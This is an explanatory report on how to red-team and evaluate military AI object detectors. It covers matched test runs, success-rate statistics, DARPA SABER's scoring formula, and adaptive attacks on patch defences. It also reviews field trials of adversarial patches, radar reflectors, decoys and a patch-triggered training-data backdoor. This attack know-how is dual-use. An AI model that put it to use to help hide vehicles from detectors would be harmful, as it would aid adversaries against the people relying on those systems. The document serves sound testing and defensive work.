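Each attacked run needs a matching run without the attack, on the same road at about the same hour. Suppose a drone's detection system misses a bare truck twice in 20 passes one morning, then misses the truck 9 times in 20 passes that afternoon, after the red team has covered it with a computed pattern. If the system would also have missed the bare truck 8 times in the afternoon, when the shadows were longer, the pattern did almost nothing.

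A plain tarpaulin of the same size is a useful third condition because it shows whether the computed pattern hides the truck any better than covering it does.

Even with matched runs, the order of the runs can bias the results. The red team needs time to fit the cover, so it will be tempted to do all the bare runs first. By the time the attacked runs begin, the analyst may be tired, which would exaggerate the attack's effect, or may have learned where on the road to look, which would hide it. Testers can avoid both problems by tossing a coin to decide which run in each pair goes first. They can save time by using two trucks of the same model, as long as they swap the cover between them in case one truck is easier to see.

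Analysts should not know which runs include an attack. If they do, they may ignore the detector and search the video themselves, and the attack will look weaker than it would in war. Withholding the schedule only partly helps, since anyone taking part in a red-team exercise expects attacks. Spreading the attacks over a longer period of ordinary work, including whole days with no attack, also helps. Whoever judges disputed footage should also not know which truck carried the pattern.

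The system can miss a truck because the detector gave it a low score, the data link dropped the relevant frames, or the analyst dismissed a correct alarm. To tell which of these happened, testers need synchronised logs of the video, the scores, the link and the analyst's actions. Without them, the blue team could spend months retraining a model when the data link was at fault. The trucks should also carry satellite trackers, so that testers know when one was in view.

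Safety limits protect people, but they can also distort the results. A self-driving vehicle on a test range needs someone who can stop it, and jamming must not reach civilian aircraft. If a safety officer halts the vehicle because a cow has wandered onto the track, an exercise that measures average speed will count the halt as a successful attack unless someone records the reason. Poisoned data and altered models need their own limits, because a copy that gets into a working system would have the same effect as a real attack.

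Both teams will want to discard runs that count against them. Suppose the red team succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, a rate of 40 percent. If it discards five failures because the cover came loose, its success rate rises to 53 percent. If the blue team instead discards four of the successes because the camera was dirty, the rate falls to 25 percent. A referee should decide which runs count, preferably before learning their results. The referee can also keep the random schedule and decide whether questionable attacks are allowed.

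SABER's published plan is weak on separating attackers from evaluators. One government team designs and evaluates the exercises and also carries out the attacks, and DARPA applies the programme's measure of red-team effectiveness to that team. DARPA may separate the two jobs within the team, but the public documents do not describe this.

Bastian plans to use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing test conditions so that an analyst can separate their effects. His two vehicles, one on the ground and one a drone, differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. He argues that tactics that cover both should carry over to new systems. That is a reasonable hope, but if an attack works on the ground vehicle and fails on the drone, the testers can't tell from the comparison which of the five differences was responsible. To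 find out, they would have to vary them one or two at a time within each exercise.

### What software can do, and what still needs a field

In automated red-teaming, software generates many variants of an attack, runs each against the system, and concentrates on those that do the most damage. It can try thousands of variants overnight and repeat the same tests on every new version of a detector.

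In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a testing "harness", according to the defence journalist Michael Peck. Testers would be able to plug in any contractor's AI and evaluate it consistently. The harness would include automated red-teaming and simulate failing networks reproducibly. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

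The comparison of people and AI is the most promising part for detectors, since it could show whether an analyst catches the errors that an attack causes. The red-teaming part may suit detectors less well, because the request mentions "adversarial prompts", which are attacks on language models, and an object detector takes no prompts. A version for drone video would need a library of altered scenes and a realistic model of the camera.

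Bastian wants to automate a different part of the job, the choice of attack techniques. By the end of SABER he hopes to have a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which ones to use. People would otherwise have to choose from a long list, and might favour the methods they know. The agent's recommendations will depend on feedback from the experiments, though, and eight week-long experiments on two vehicles will provide little of it.

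Automated tests can also mislead if the simulation is wrong. Software that searches for the detector's weakest point may find a flaw in the simulated lighting that no real truck could exploit, or underrate an attack that works outdoors, such as Woo and Lee's roof patch. Automated tools test only what their designers included. A program limited to altering images of intruders would not have found the diversion that lured the drone away in the Software Engineering Institute's wargame.

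A fixed set of automated attacks becomes a less useful test over time, because blue-team developers who see the results after every update will gradually tune the detector to pass, even if they don't mean to. The red team can guard against this by reserving some attacks for live exercises.

A CSIAC briefing (2023) on the future of cyber testing suggests feeding automated and continuous tests into the overall evaluation, and holding dedicated events when testers need data that the routine tests can't supply. The army could sensibly do the same with a truck detector, running the automated attacks after every software update and testing on the road again when the drone gets a new camera or intelligence officers learn that the enemy has changed its methods.

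## Scoring the results and deciding what they prove

After an exercise, testers usually start with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the detector made the intended error. This number can mislead badly by itself because it includes errors the detector would have made without the attack.

### Success rates and ordinary errors

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 12 attack methods on 13 AI models that answer questions about physical scenes, such as how a vehicle will move next. It counted an attack as a success whenever the model answered wrongly. One method, which alters only small regions of the picture to keep the attack physically plausible, succeeded 33.0 percent of the time on average. But the models answered 32.9 percent of the questions wrongly with no attack, so the method barely raised the error rate.

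The same success rates would have misled anyone choosing between models. This attack made no real difference to either model's error rate, which went from 27.2 to 27.5 percent for Qwen3.5-122B and from 40.4 to 40.1 percent for Cosmos-Reason1-7B. Qwen would look much harder to fool to someone who compared only the results under attack, but the gap exists because Cosmos is worse at the task.

Readers can work this out because Lou and colleagues also published each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered cases it gets right. As a crude control, they blended each picture with one depicting the mistake they wanted the model to make, without optimising the result. This produced errors 44.8 percent of the time, and only six of the optimised attacks beat that rate.

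Under the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests, testers keep a sequestered test set, which shares no examples with the training data and which the developers never see. Testers should also add to it over time. If the developers have already tuned the detector on the test pictures, its measured clean accuracy will be too high, and some of its ordinary errors in the field will be mistaken for the effects of the red team's attacks.

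Matched runs allow a more precise count of the misses an attack causes. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 bare trucks. When the red team covers the same trucks, the detector misses 25 of those 90 but finds 5 of the 10 it missed before. It now misses 30 trucks, so the attack's crude success rate is 30 percent. Among the trucks the detector found bare, the attack's success rate is 25 out of 90, or 28 percent. The best measure of how much the attack harmed the detector is the increase in misses, which is only 20 percentage points.

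Comparing success rates from different exercises is harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if both are good estimates of the same kind of quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot break its rules), but the argument also applies to detectors. Testers should state what counts as a success, what range of goals the attacker pursued, and the test conditions, including what the attacker knew. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix.

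The way testers combine attempts can greatly change the result. If a pattern hides a truck on 20 percent of passes, and the red team counts a success when at least one of ten independent passes works, its success rate is 89 percent. Video can lower the success rate instead, because the truck has to escape notice in frame after frame, as RAND calculated for drone footage.

Scoring can also be wrong. If the scoring software counts a truck as found whenever the detector draws a box nearby, it will count a box around a neighbouring farmhouse as a detection of the truck, making the attack look weaker than it was.

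### Decoys and lost missions

A commander cares about a detector's errors because of how they affect the mission, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". The Department of Defense manual lists precision, recall and robustness to adversarial inputs among the measures for a model, but it also requires testers to evaluate the model inside the whole system, including response time, workload and the people who use it.

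Decoys show why this is necessary. Suppose a detector searches 10,000 image tiles, of which 20 contain a target, and finds 90 percent of the targets. It also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the empty tiles. The formula for precision is

precision = *rn* / (*rn* + *f*(*N* − *n*))

where *N* is the number of tiles, *n* the number with targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Now the enemy scatters decoys that raise the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. An analyst takes 30 seconds to check each alarm and has two hours.

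| | Before the decoys | With the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the detector reports | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 100 | 499 |
| Precision | 15% | 3.5% |
| Time to check every alarm | 59 minutes | 4 hours 18 minutes |
| Targets the analyst confirms in two hours | 18 | about 8 |

The detector still reports every target it reported before, but the analyst confirms about ten fewer. A test that counts only the detector's misses would therefore show no harm. The last row is calculated for an analyst who checks alarms in random order. If he starts with the highest scores instead, the damage depends on whether the decoys score higher than the real targets, so the testers should record whether they do.

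The amount the enemy spends to waste an hour of an analyst's time is a better measure of a decoy than its success rate. Four hundred decoys that always raise an alarm cause as many false alarms as 2,000 that do so a fifth of the time. If each decoy of the second kind costs a tenth as much, the enemy will prefer that kind, because it causes the same number of false alarms for half the money.

### SABER's single score

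DARPA's SABER programme combines harm, time and cost into one number, which Bastian calls AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1/(θ<sub>P</sub>·P + θ<sub>T</sub>·T + θ<sub>C</sub>·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. If a ground vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ weights add up to 1. R rises when an attack becomes more damaging, quicker or cheaper.

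The table shows four cases with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. For the first attack, the denominator is 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.525, and 1 divided by 0.525 is 1.90.

| | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.90 |
| A more damaging attack | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| A quicker, cheaper attack | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

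Bastian wants R to rise above its month 1 level by 10 percent in month 3, 20 percent in month 6 and 40 percent in month 9. If the first attack is the baseline, the more damaging one meets the final target. The quicker, cheaper attack meets it too, although it slows the vehicle no more than the first attack did. An engineer deciding whether to change the sensors would want to know whether the attacks had become more damaging or only quicker and cheaper, but R doesn't distinguish between the two.

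The bottom row shows that, with these weights, a red team that does nothing scores higher than one that cuts the vehicle's speed by 40 percent. An attack outscores doing nothing only if θ<sub>P</sub>(1 − P) is greater than θ<sub>T</sub>·T + θ<sub>C</sub>·C. Bastian's solicitation leaves the weights open, and raising the weight on performance to 0.55 would put the first attack ahead. Whoever sets the weights should check whether doing nothing can outscore an attack that degrades performance.

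The scaling of time and cost needs similar care. Bastian plans to set it after the baseline experiment in each exercise. If the first attack takes five hours and the evaluators set the maximum at ten, T is 0.5. If they set the maximum at 20, T is 0.25 and R rises from 1.90 to 2.16 for the same attack. The weights may also differ between the ground and drone exercises, so nobody should compare scores across the two.

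The score also depends on which costs go into C. DARPA told contractors that their research and development costs would affect the score, and that it would measure the computing they used. Research can cost far more than materials. Kitware's SABER contract alone is worth $4 million, although that pays for much more than one attack. An enemy who spends $400,000 designing a pattern and $200 printing each copy pays $40,200 a truck to hide ten trucks, but only $600 a truck to hide a thousand. Reporting the design cost separately from the cost of each copy lets readers work out the total for the enemy they have in mind.

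Bastian's two public accounts of the drone exercise seem to conflict. His slides divide the "mission failure rate" under attack by the success rate without attack. Suppose the drones normally complete 90 percent of their missions. An attack that cuts this to 45 percent leaves a failure rate of 55 percent, so P would be 0.61. A stronger attack that cuts it to 18 percent would raise P to 0.91 and so get a lower score. The solicitation avoids this problem by dividing performance under attack by the same measure without attack, and it gives the red team's aim as reducing the drones' success rate. P is then 0.5 for the weaker attack and 0.2 for the stronger one. The slides define their symbols in the same way, so "failure rate" probably describes what the red team is trying to achieve.

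The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. In the table, 1/R falls from 0.525 to 0.375 as the attack gets worse for the vehicle, so a lower value must mean a higher risk. Without that explanation, a commander could easily take a low value to mean low risk.

R is still reasonable for tracking whether one team is improving on one system. Bastian says he intends it to show a range of trade-offs, and his slides plot P, T and C on separate axes. DARPA should publish those three figures with the weights and scaling, or at least give them to the armed forces if they are secret. DARPA also calls stealth and repeatability important, but the formula has no term for either, so they should be reported separately. DARPA will also count harm to the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle, and a single value of P cannot show whether the machine or the supervisor failed.

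### One success and thirty failures

A single attack that works repeatedly proves that the detector has a weakness, even if 50 others failed, because the enemy only needs the one that works.

A success that nobody has repeated is weaker evidence that a pattern works. If the detector misses a bare truck on 10 percent of passes, the chance that it misses a truck with a useless pattern three times in a row is one in a thousand. But if the red team tries 200 patterns, three passes each, the chance that at least one scores three out of three is about 18 percent, even if none of the patterns works. The remedy is to test the winning pattern again on new passes and leave the original three out of the count.

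Even when a weakness is real, its success rate may be very uncertain. If a pattern succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 percent. A second pattern that succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts, or 65 percent, may be no better than the first.

Failure is harder to interpret. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can ask how high *p* could be before a run of failures that long became surprising. With a 95 percent confidence level, they set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

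*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 30 trials without a success, the upper bound is about 9.5 percent. If the true rate is that high and the enemy sends 20 trucks, about two can be expected to get past, with an 86 percent chance that at least one does. Lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 59 trials without a success, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. Few armies will run 299 trials to test one tarpaulin, so it makes sense to decide before the exercise how small a risk is worth ruling out.

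The trials must also be independent, but in the field they often aren't. Thirty frames from one pass show the same truck in the same light, so they are closer to one trial than to 30. If an attack works only under cloud, 30 passes spread over three sunny days may count for little more than three trials. With three trials, the bound is 63 percent.

The bound covers only the attack the team tried, under the conditions of the test. Thirty failures with a printed roof pattern provide no statistical evidence about netting, jamming or a better roof pattern. A red team's report of no successes is evidence about its own attacks, so how reassuring the report is depends on how good the team was.

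### Attackers who adapt to the defence

When the red team retests a repaired detector, it needs to use both its old attacks and adaptive attacks, whose designers know about the defence and try to get round it.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed the importance of strong adaptive attacks in testing image classifiers by breaking 13 published defences. The inventors of those defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but had not attacked them well enough.

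The problem has persisted with object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, using 94 kinds of adversarial patch and 11 person detectors. In the main test of nine defences, patches cut the undefended detectors' average precision to about 31 percent. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent, and PAD raised it to 76 percent.

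Those scores are averages over many patches and detectors, but an enemy will look for the worst case. In their worst cases, NutNet scored 56 percent and PAD scored 41 percent. A third defence, Zmask, averaged 57 percent but fell to 6 percent in its worst case. A buyer who saw only the averages might think Zmask gave mediocre protection, when it gave hardly any against the most effective patch.

The ranking changed again when the attackers adapted. Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass SAC, a defence that finds patches and removes them. NutNet had done much better than DIFFender against ordinary patches, but it was more vulnerable to adaptive attack. PAD remained relatively robust, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video. In photographs of real printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches, which made the detector fail.

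Knowing why a defence survived helps in judging whether it will last. PAD uses a large, complex model and DIFFender uses a random process, both of which make it hard for an attacker to calculate a good patch. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned in 2018 that obstacles of this kind can give "a false sense of security", because an attacker may find another way to do the calculation. The defences Zmask and Jedi check for properties that a patch seems to need to work, so an attacker who removes those properties weakens his own patch. This is a better reason to expect a defence to last, though neither Zmask nor Jedi protected the detectors very well to begin with.

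A convenient measure can also mislead a blue team. Some inventors score a defence by how accurately it locates patches in the picture. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard was the best at this and NutNet was only average, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A blue team can avoid this problem by measuring whether the detector still finds the person.

The 2026 paper *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes an attacker who doesn't know which defence is installed as weaker but more realistic. That is fair for the first few weeks, but later the enemy may capture the system, read the research behind it or notice that his trucks are no longer getting past the detector. Even an enemy who doesn't know the defence could beat it by happening to choose the right texture. In the same paper's physical tests, SAC raised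 one detector's average precision from 0.2 to 61 percent against one printed texture, but left it at 6 percent against another.

When an adaptive attack fails, testers need to know whether the defence stopped it or the attack was simply bad. They can check by trying the same attack on the undefended detector. *AdROD* (2026) does this for a self-driving-car defence that generates several versions of the detector, so that one patch has to fool them all. Patches designed to beat the defence failed against it but still hid objects from the undefended detector, so the attack itself was working. A second attack also tried to make the different versions respond alike. When the researchers put too much emphasis on this aim, the patches became weaker even against the undefended detector, so their failure against the defence is weaker evidence that it works. *AdROD* reports that the defence held up,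 but its developers ran the attacks themselves, and an outside team might do better.

Retraining also creates a risk that a detector shown hundreds of patched trucks will learn to report the patch instead of the truck. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), which studies attackers and defenders improving in turn, guards against this by also placing patches at random spots in the test images. An army could run a similar test by draping the pattern over a haystack. If the retrained detector reports a truck, the enemy can use the pattern as a decoy.

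### What the report should contain

The red team's record of versions, access and attempts lets others repeat the attacks. The report to the commander must also show what the results prove, and a table of counts does this better than a score or grade. The table below uses invented figures for the truck exercise. The red team wins a journey if the truck gets through without a confirmed alarm.

| Condition | Journeys the red team won | 95% confidence interval | Cost per truck |
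|---|---|---|---|
| Bare truck | 3 of 30 | 2–27% | none |
| Plain tarpaulin | 9 of 30 | 15–49% | $150 |
| Computed pattern | 12 of 30 | 23–59% | $600 |
| *After the blue team retrains the detector* | | | |
| Bare truck | 4 of 30 | 4–31% | none |
| Same pattern | 0 of 30 | up to 9.5% | $600 |
| New pattern, designed with knowledge of the retraining | 14 of 30 | 28–66% | $600 |

The report should give, beneath the table, the money and time spent designing each pattern, in this case perhaps $9,000 and three weeks for the first and four days for the second. It should also give false alarms per day before and after retraining, and the number of losses that came from the detector, the data link and the analyst. If engineers compressed the model to fit on the drone, the report must state whether the tests used the compressed version, because compression can change a model's behaviour. The Department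 of Defense manual tells testers to consider this. It also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so the results may not hold after the next retraining even if nobody adds new pictures.

The commander can conclude from this table that the computed pattern works, since trucks under it escaped detection four times as often as bare ones, but not that it works better than the plain tarpaulin, because a difference of three journeys could easily be chance. If he has to choose which to worry about, he has reason to choose the tarpaulin, because it is cheaper and needs no experts.

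Retraining taught the detector to handle the first pattern, but a second pattern that took only four days to design still defeated it, so the army should not count on the repair lasting long. The retrained detector also caught trucks with the first pattern more reliably than bare ones. That may be luck, or the detector may have learned to look for the pattern itself. The testers can find out in a morning by putting the pattern on a haystack and checking whether the detector reports a truck.

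## What tests on image and radar detectors have found

The fullest public account of a field attack on a military-style image detector comes from RAND. Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler in the California desert from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed adversarial patches. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which favoured the attacker. The filming conditions were less favourable, with bright sun, dust thrown up by the jeep, and trees that sometimes hid part of it.

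The team trained three versions of a widely used detector, one on satellite pictures, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, and then attacked them. None had a category for jeeps, so the researchers checked whether each version drew a box around the jeep, whatever label it gave. Without patches, all three drew a box in most frames, although the satellite version often labelled the jeep a building.

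On a computer, the patches cut the detectors' scores almost to zero. Outdoors, they disrupted the boxes that the detectors drew around objects at about 100 feet but stopped working above that height, because the pattern was no longer clear in the picture. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to defeat aircraft watching from much farther away, which would limit the method to targets that rarely move.

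Five of the same researchers judged the patches more harshly in a paper on what appears to be the same trial. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 video sequences, most of them filmed from 400 feet, and a patch four feet square on the jeep's roof. The researchers found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two publications may define success differently. In the RAND report's example from 100 feet, the detector drew two boxes on the jeep instead of one, an error that would still send an analyst to the right spot. Neither publication reports the number of frames in which the detectors missed the jeep with and without a patch, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate.

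### What "almost to zero" meant

The computer results also need careful interpretation, because RAND measured detection by mean average precision. Hartnett and colleagues also published mean average recall, which better shows how often the detector missed objects. The table gives both measures for the larger of their two patch sizes, with a random pattern of the same size as a control.

| Detector's training pictures | Measure | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
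|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Precision | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| | Recall | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Aerial, cars | Precision | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| | Recall | 62% | 38% | 1% |
| Drone, Humvee | Precision | 71% | 71% | 2% |
| | Recall | 77% | 76% | 73% |

The patch made cars disappear from the aerial detector's results, but the Humvee detector still found nearly as many Humvees as before. Its precision collapsed because it also reported objects inside the patch and scored them higher than the Humvee. The count of Humvees found (recall) includes boxes with low scores, so a unit using a high threshold might still have missed the Humvee. The satellite detector's results prove little because it scored only 5 percent before the attack, while the winner of a public competition on the same kind of pictures scored 28 percent.

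In the desert trial, Hartnett and colleagues fixed the patch to a jeep so they could film it against many backgrounds. They acknowledged that someone who wanted to hide a jeep would not do this with this kind of patch, since the false boxes would land on the jeep. The failure is therefore good evidence against this kind of patch, but weak evidence against patches designed to lower a detector's confidence that a vehicle is there.

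Size was probably the main reason the patches failed outdoors. One pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide covered 48 metres of ground, while the printed version was about 1.2 metres wide. In a computer test, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its original size was enough to remove its effect. One patch whose training was meant to make it tolerate changes in size did no better outdoors.

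To check for a simple mistake, the researchers also photographed the patches close up with a phone. The detector reported false objects on the patches and nothing on a blank white wall. Patches added digitally to the desert pictures also worked, so the attack failed at some point between printing the patches and photographing them from the drone.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND had a second argument for not worrying much about patches on moving vehicles. Suppose a patch hides a truck in 99 frames out of 100. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the detector would still find the truck once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for clever software to track it. The formula is

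average gap = 1 / (*f*(1 − *s*))

where *f* is the number of frames the detector examines each second and *s* is the share of frames in which the attack works. With 30 frames a second and a success rate of 0.99, the answer is 3.3 seconds.

Thirty frames a second is a normal rate for video, but a small computer on a drone may not run the detector on every frame. If the detector processes five frames a second, the average gap is 20 seconds, and at one frame a second it is 100 seconds.

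The RAND report's other assumption, stated in a note, is that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If that were true, a truck in view for a minute would have about one chance in 70 million of never being detected. But neighbouring frames are not independent, because a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the detector still finds the truck in one frame out of 100, an average of one detected frame every 3.3 seconds, but the detections come in one-second bursts, perhaps when the truck turns and shows its side. The bursts would then be about 100 seconds apart, and a truck that crosses open ground in a minute would have a better than even chance of not being found.

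Clustered detections also help the defender. To limit false alarms, tracking software may ignore a detection unless others follow quickly. Suppose it requires three detections within five frames. If the detector misses a truck in 99 percent of frames, and the misses are independent, the truck would meet that test only about once every hour and a half, while a one-second burst of detections would meet it immediately. The useful measures are therefore how long the truck goes undetected and whether the software ever starts a track, and RAND reported neither.

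Zhang and colleagues describe an experimental Uber car that detected a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 but failed to track her, and killed her. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

### Patches that worked from higher up

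An Australian team had already hidden cars from an aerial detector at heights greater than RAND's 100 feet. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches of about one square metre on the roofs of ordinary cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres (nearly 200 feet).

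The patches cut the detector's average confidence in the cars by 25 to 80 percent. In three of the examples, cars that normally scored above 0.9 scored 0.32, 0.40 and 0.29 with patches on or around them. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all three cars, while one with a threshold of 0.3 would miss only the one that scored 0.29.

The results varied a great deal. With a roof patch in the sun, the white car's score was 29 percent of normal in the side street but 75 percent in the car park. A patch that works well at one site and badly at another is likely to fail in long runs of frames, which is another reason to doubt that errors are independent from frame to frame.

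Two differences from RAND's trial probably explain much of the disagreement. Du and colleagues designed their patches to lower the detector's confidence in the car, whereas RAND designed its patches to cause errors in general. Du and colleagues also designed each patch with pictures of the same street or car park where they tested it, taken from the same height, while RAND tested its patches in a desert that was not in the pictures used to make them. The Australian test is therefore closer to the case of an enemy who parks in the same place every day under a drone that keeps to the same height, while RAND's is closer to that of a convoy on an unfamiliar road.

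A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which varies with the lens and camera as well as the height, so 100 feet is not a general limit. If an army buys a better lens to recognise trucks from farther away, the patches on the trucks' roofs will also be clearer.

In computer tests by Du and colleagues, random patterns on the roof cut confidence by 29 percent in the side street and 51 percent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 percent for computed patterns. They did not print a random pattern as a control, so some of the effect outdoors may have come from covering part of the car.

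Woo and Lee's outdoor figures, published five years later, are the same as those of Du and colleagues, whom their table credits, so the two papers amount to one field experiment. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, computed patches cut mean average precision from 56 percent to between 4 and 11 percent, while random patterns cut it to between 20 and 40 percent.

### Newer tests of decals and camouflage

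The most careful recent test found much smaller effects. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used only decals that would fit on a vehicle's roof, in colours a printer could produce. They tested them on 2,534 simulated pictures of a box truck and two pickups, taken from about 20 to 60 metres up. Compared with an ordinary printed design of the same size, the decals raised the share of vehicles missed by at most 2.6 percentage points for any of the four detectors.

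Segmentation models, which label every pixel in a picture instead of drawing boxes, varied far more. One missed 77 percent of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried the computed decal, compared with 17 percent when they carried the ordinary design. Another missed less than 2 percent. An army that tested only one of these models could overestimate or underestimate how vulnerable segmentation models are to the decal.

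The computed decal's apparent advantage also depended on the control. A third segmentation model lost 12.7 percent of vehicles under the computed decal, 8.2 percent under a plain grey square of the same size and 0.1 percent under the ordinary design. On the box truck, almost anything on the roof helped this model recognise the vehicle, so the attack could backfire.

Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate patch for each of 24 overhead pictures, and every patch worked. A single printable decal designed for all the vehicles worked on only 42 percent of the same pictures. This difference is one reason published pictures of successful attacks can look so impressive. An enemy cannot repaint a truck for each frame of video, so a red team should test one pattern over a whole journey.

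Shrestha and colleagues tested their attack physically by putting printed decals on die-cast model cars, and it never succeeded. They calculated that its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent, which at 95 percent confidence corresponds to about 21 attempts without a success. The attack's success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, so the physical test was too small to show that printing had weakened it.

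Toy cars are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale Audis for its real-world test. The method has some merit, because a car one twenty-fourth the size fills as many pixels when the camera is one twenty-fourth as far away. But a short, steady indoor shot leaves out haze, dust and the movement of a drone.

Attacks did better in *VFACamou* (2026), which reports that clothing patterns meant to fool both drone-borne detectors and human observers significantly lowered detection rates on several detectors. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often have limited success when light, viewing angle and surroundings change. When Zhang and colleagues tried to repeat published attacks, some failed, and the team suspected that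 the inventors had shown only their best examples.

Shared photographs make such selection harder. In 2019 DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme to develop defences for machine learning and ways to test them. Its public resources include APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches are meant to make detectors report objects that are not there, so the collection covers the false alarms that RAND left out. Rival teams can test their defences on the same real photographs without printing anything. But the patches date from about 2020 and target the detectors of that time, so they are not a serious test of a new detector.

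### Reflectors in radar images

RAND ran its radar test entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle, using public Air Force radar images of the vehicles placed on larger radar scenes. They then simulated the bright spot that a small metal reflector would produce.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
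| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The random placement is a good control because it shows that extra bright spots alone did not confuse the detector. Retraining removed almost all the damage. Zhang and colleagues added that a reflector is a poor way to hide anyway, because a bright spot attracts attention and the army can send a camera to look.

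These figures combine finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. A detector that called every tank a truck would lose precision without missing any vehicles, so the fall from 57 to 32 percent does not show how many more vehicles the tested detector missed. The RAND team also did not report an attack adapted to the retrained detector. A red team could try larger reflectors, or place one in an empty field as a decoy.

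Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI adds little to radar's existing weaknesses. An enemy who can transmit false signals may deceive a human radar analyst as easily as a detector, so he has no reason to target the AI specifically. This reasonably answers whether AI makes radar less safe, but a commander who has to find the vehicle faces the same problem whether the enemy fools the analyst or the detector.

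### Poisoned training pictures

*AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detection, tested poisoned training data, whereas the attacks above all begin once the detector is in service. The researchers assembled a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and planted a backdoor that a patch would trigger. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of the training data, and they questioned whether it would be practical.

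The share of training data an enemy can poison depends on how he gets access to it. An enemy who can stage 500 misleading scenes for an army's drones to film controls 1 percent of a training set of 50,000 pictures. He may control all of it if the army downloads its pictures from a public collection that he runs. A threat model for poisoning should therefore include the share of the data the enemy can reach.

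The same study found that existing methods for spotting poisoned pictures worked poorly. The researchers' own method did better, but they warned that the field needs larger, more representative military datasets to judge the risk properly.

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a much simpler attack. DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot's detector to recognise people, using a group of Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it without being detected.

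All eight evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and walked disguised as one. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and these five didn't look like that.

The Marines needed no copy of the model and no knowledge of machine learning. Their success supports RAND's view that an enemy will usually have simpler options than a computed pattern. It gives no reason to trust the detectors, since this one failed against a box.

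It is still an anecdote from one day with one detector. Scharre gives no baseline for how often the robot would have missed the same Marines walking normally at the same distance. An analyst watching the video would probably have noticed a moving box. The engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data the next day, though the Marines might then have found another way to evade the detector.

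### Deception in Ukraine

Deception has been common in the war in Ukraine, but there is little public evidence that it has fooled automated recognition. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The copies had fooled the human operators of Russian drones, who saw them and passed on their positions.

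In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from small drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Neither she nor Russia published a measurement of how well this works.

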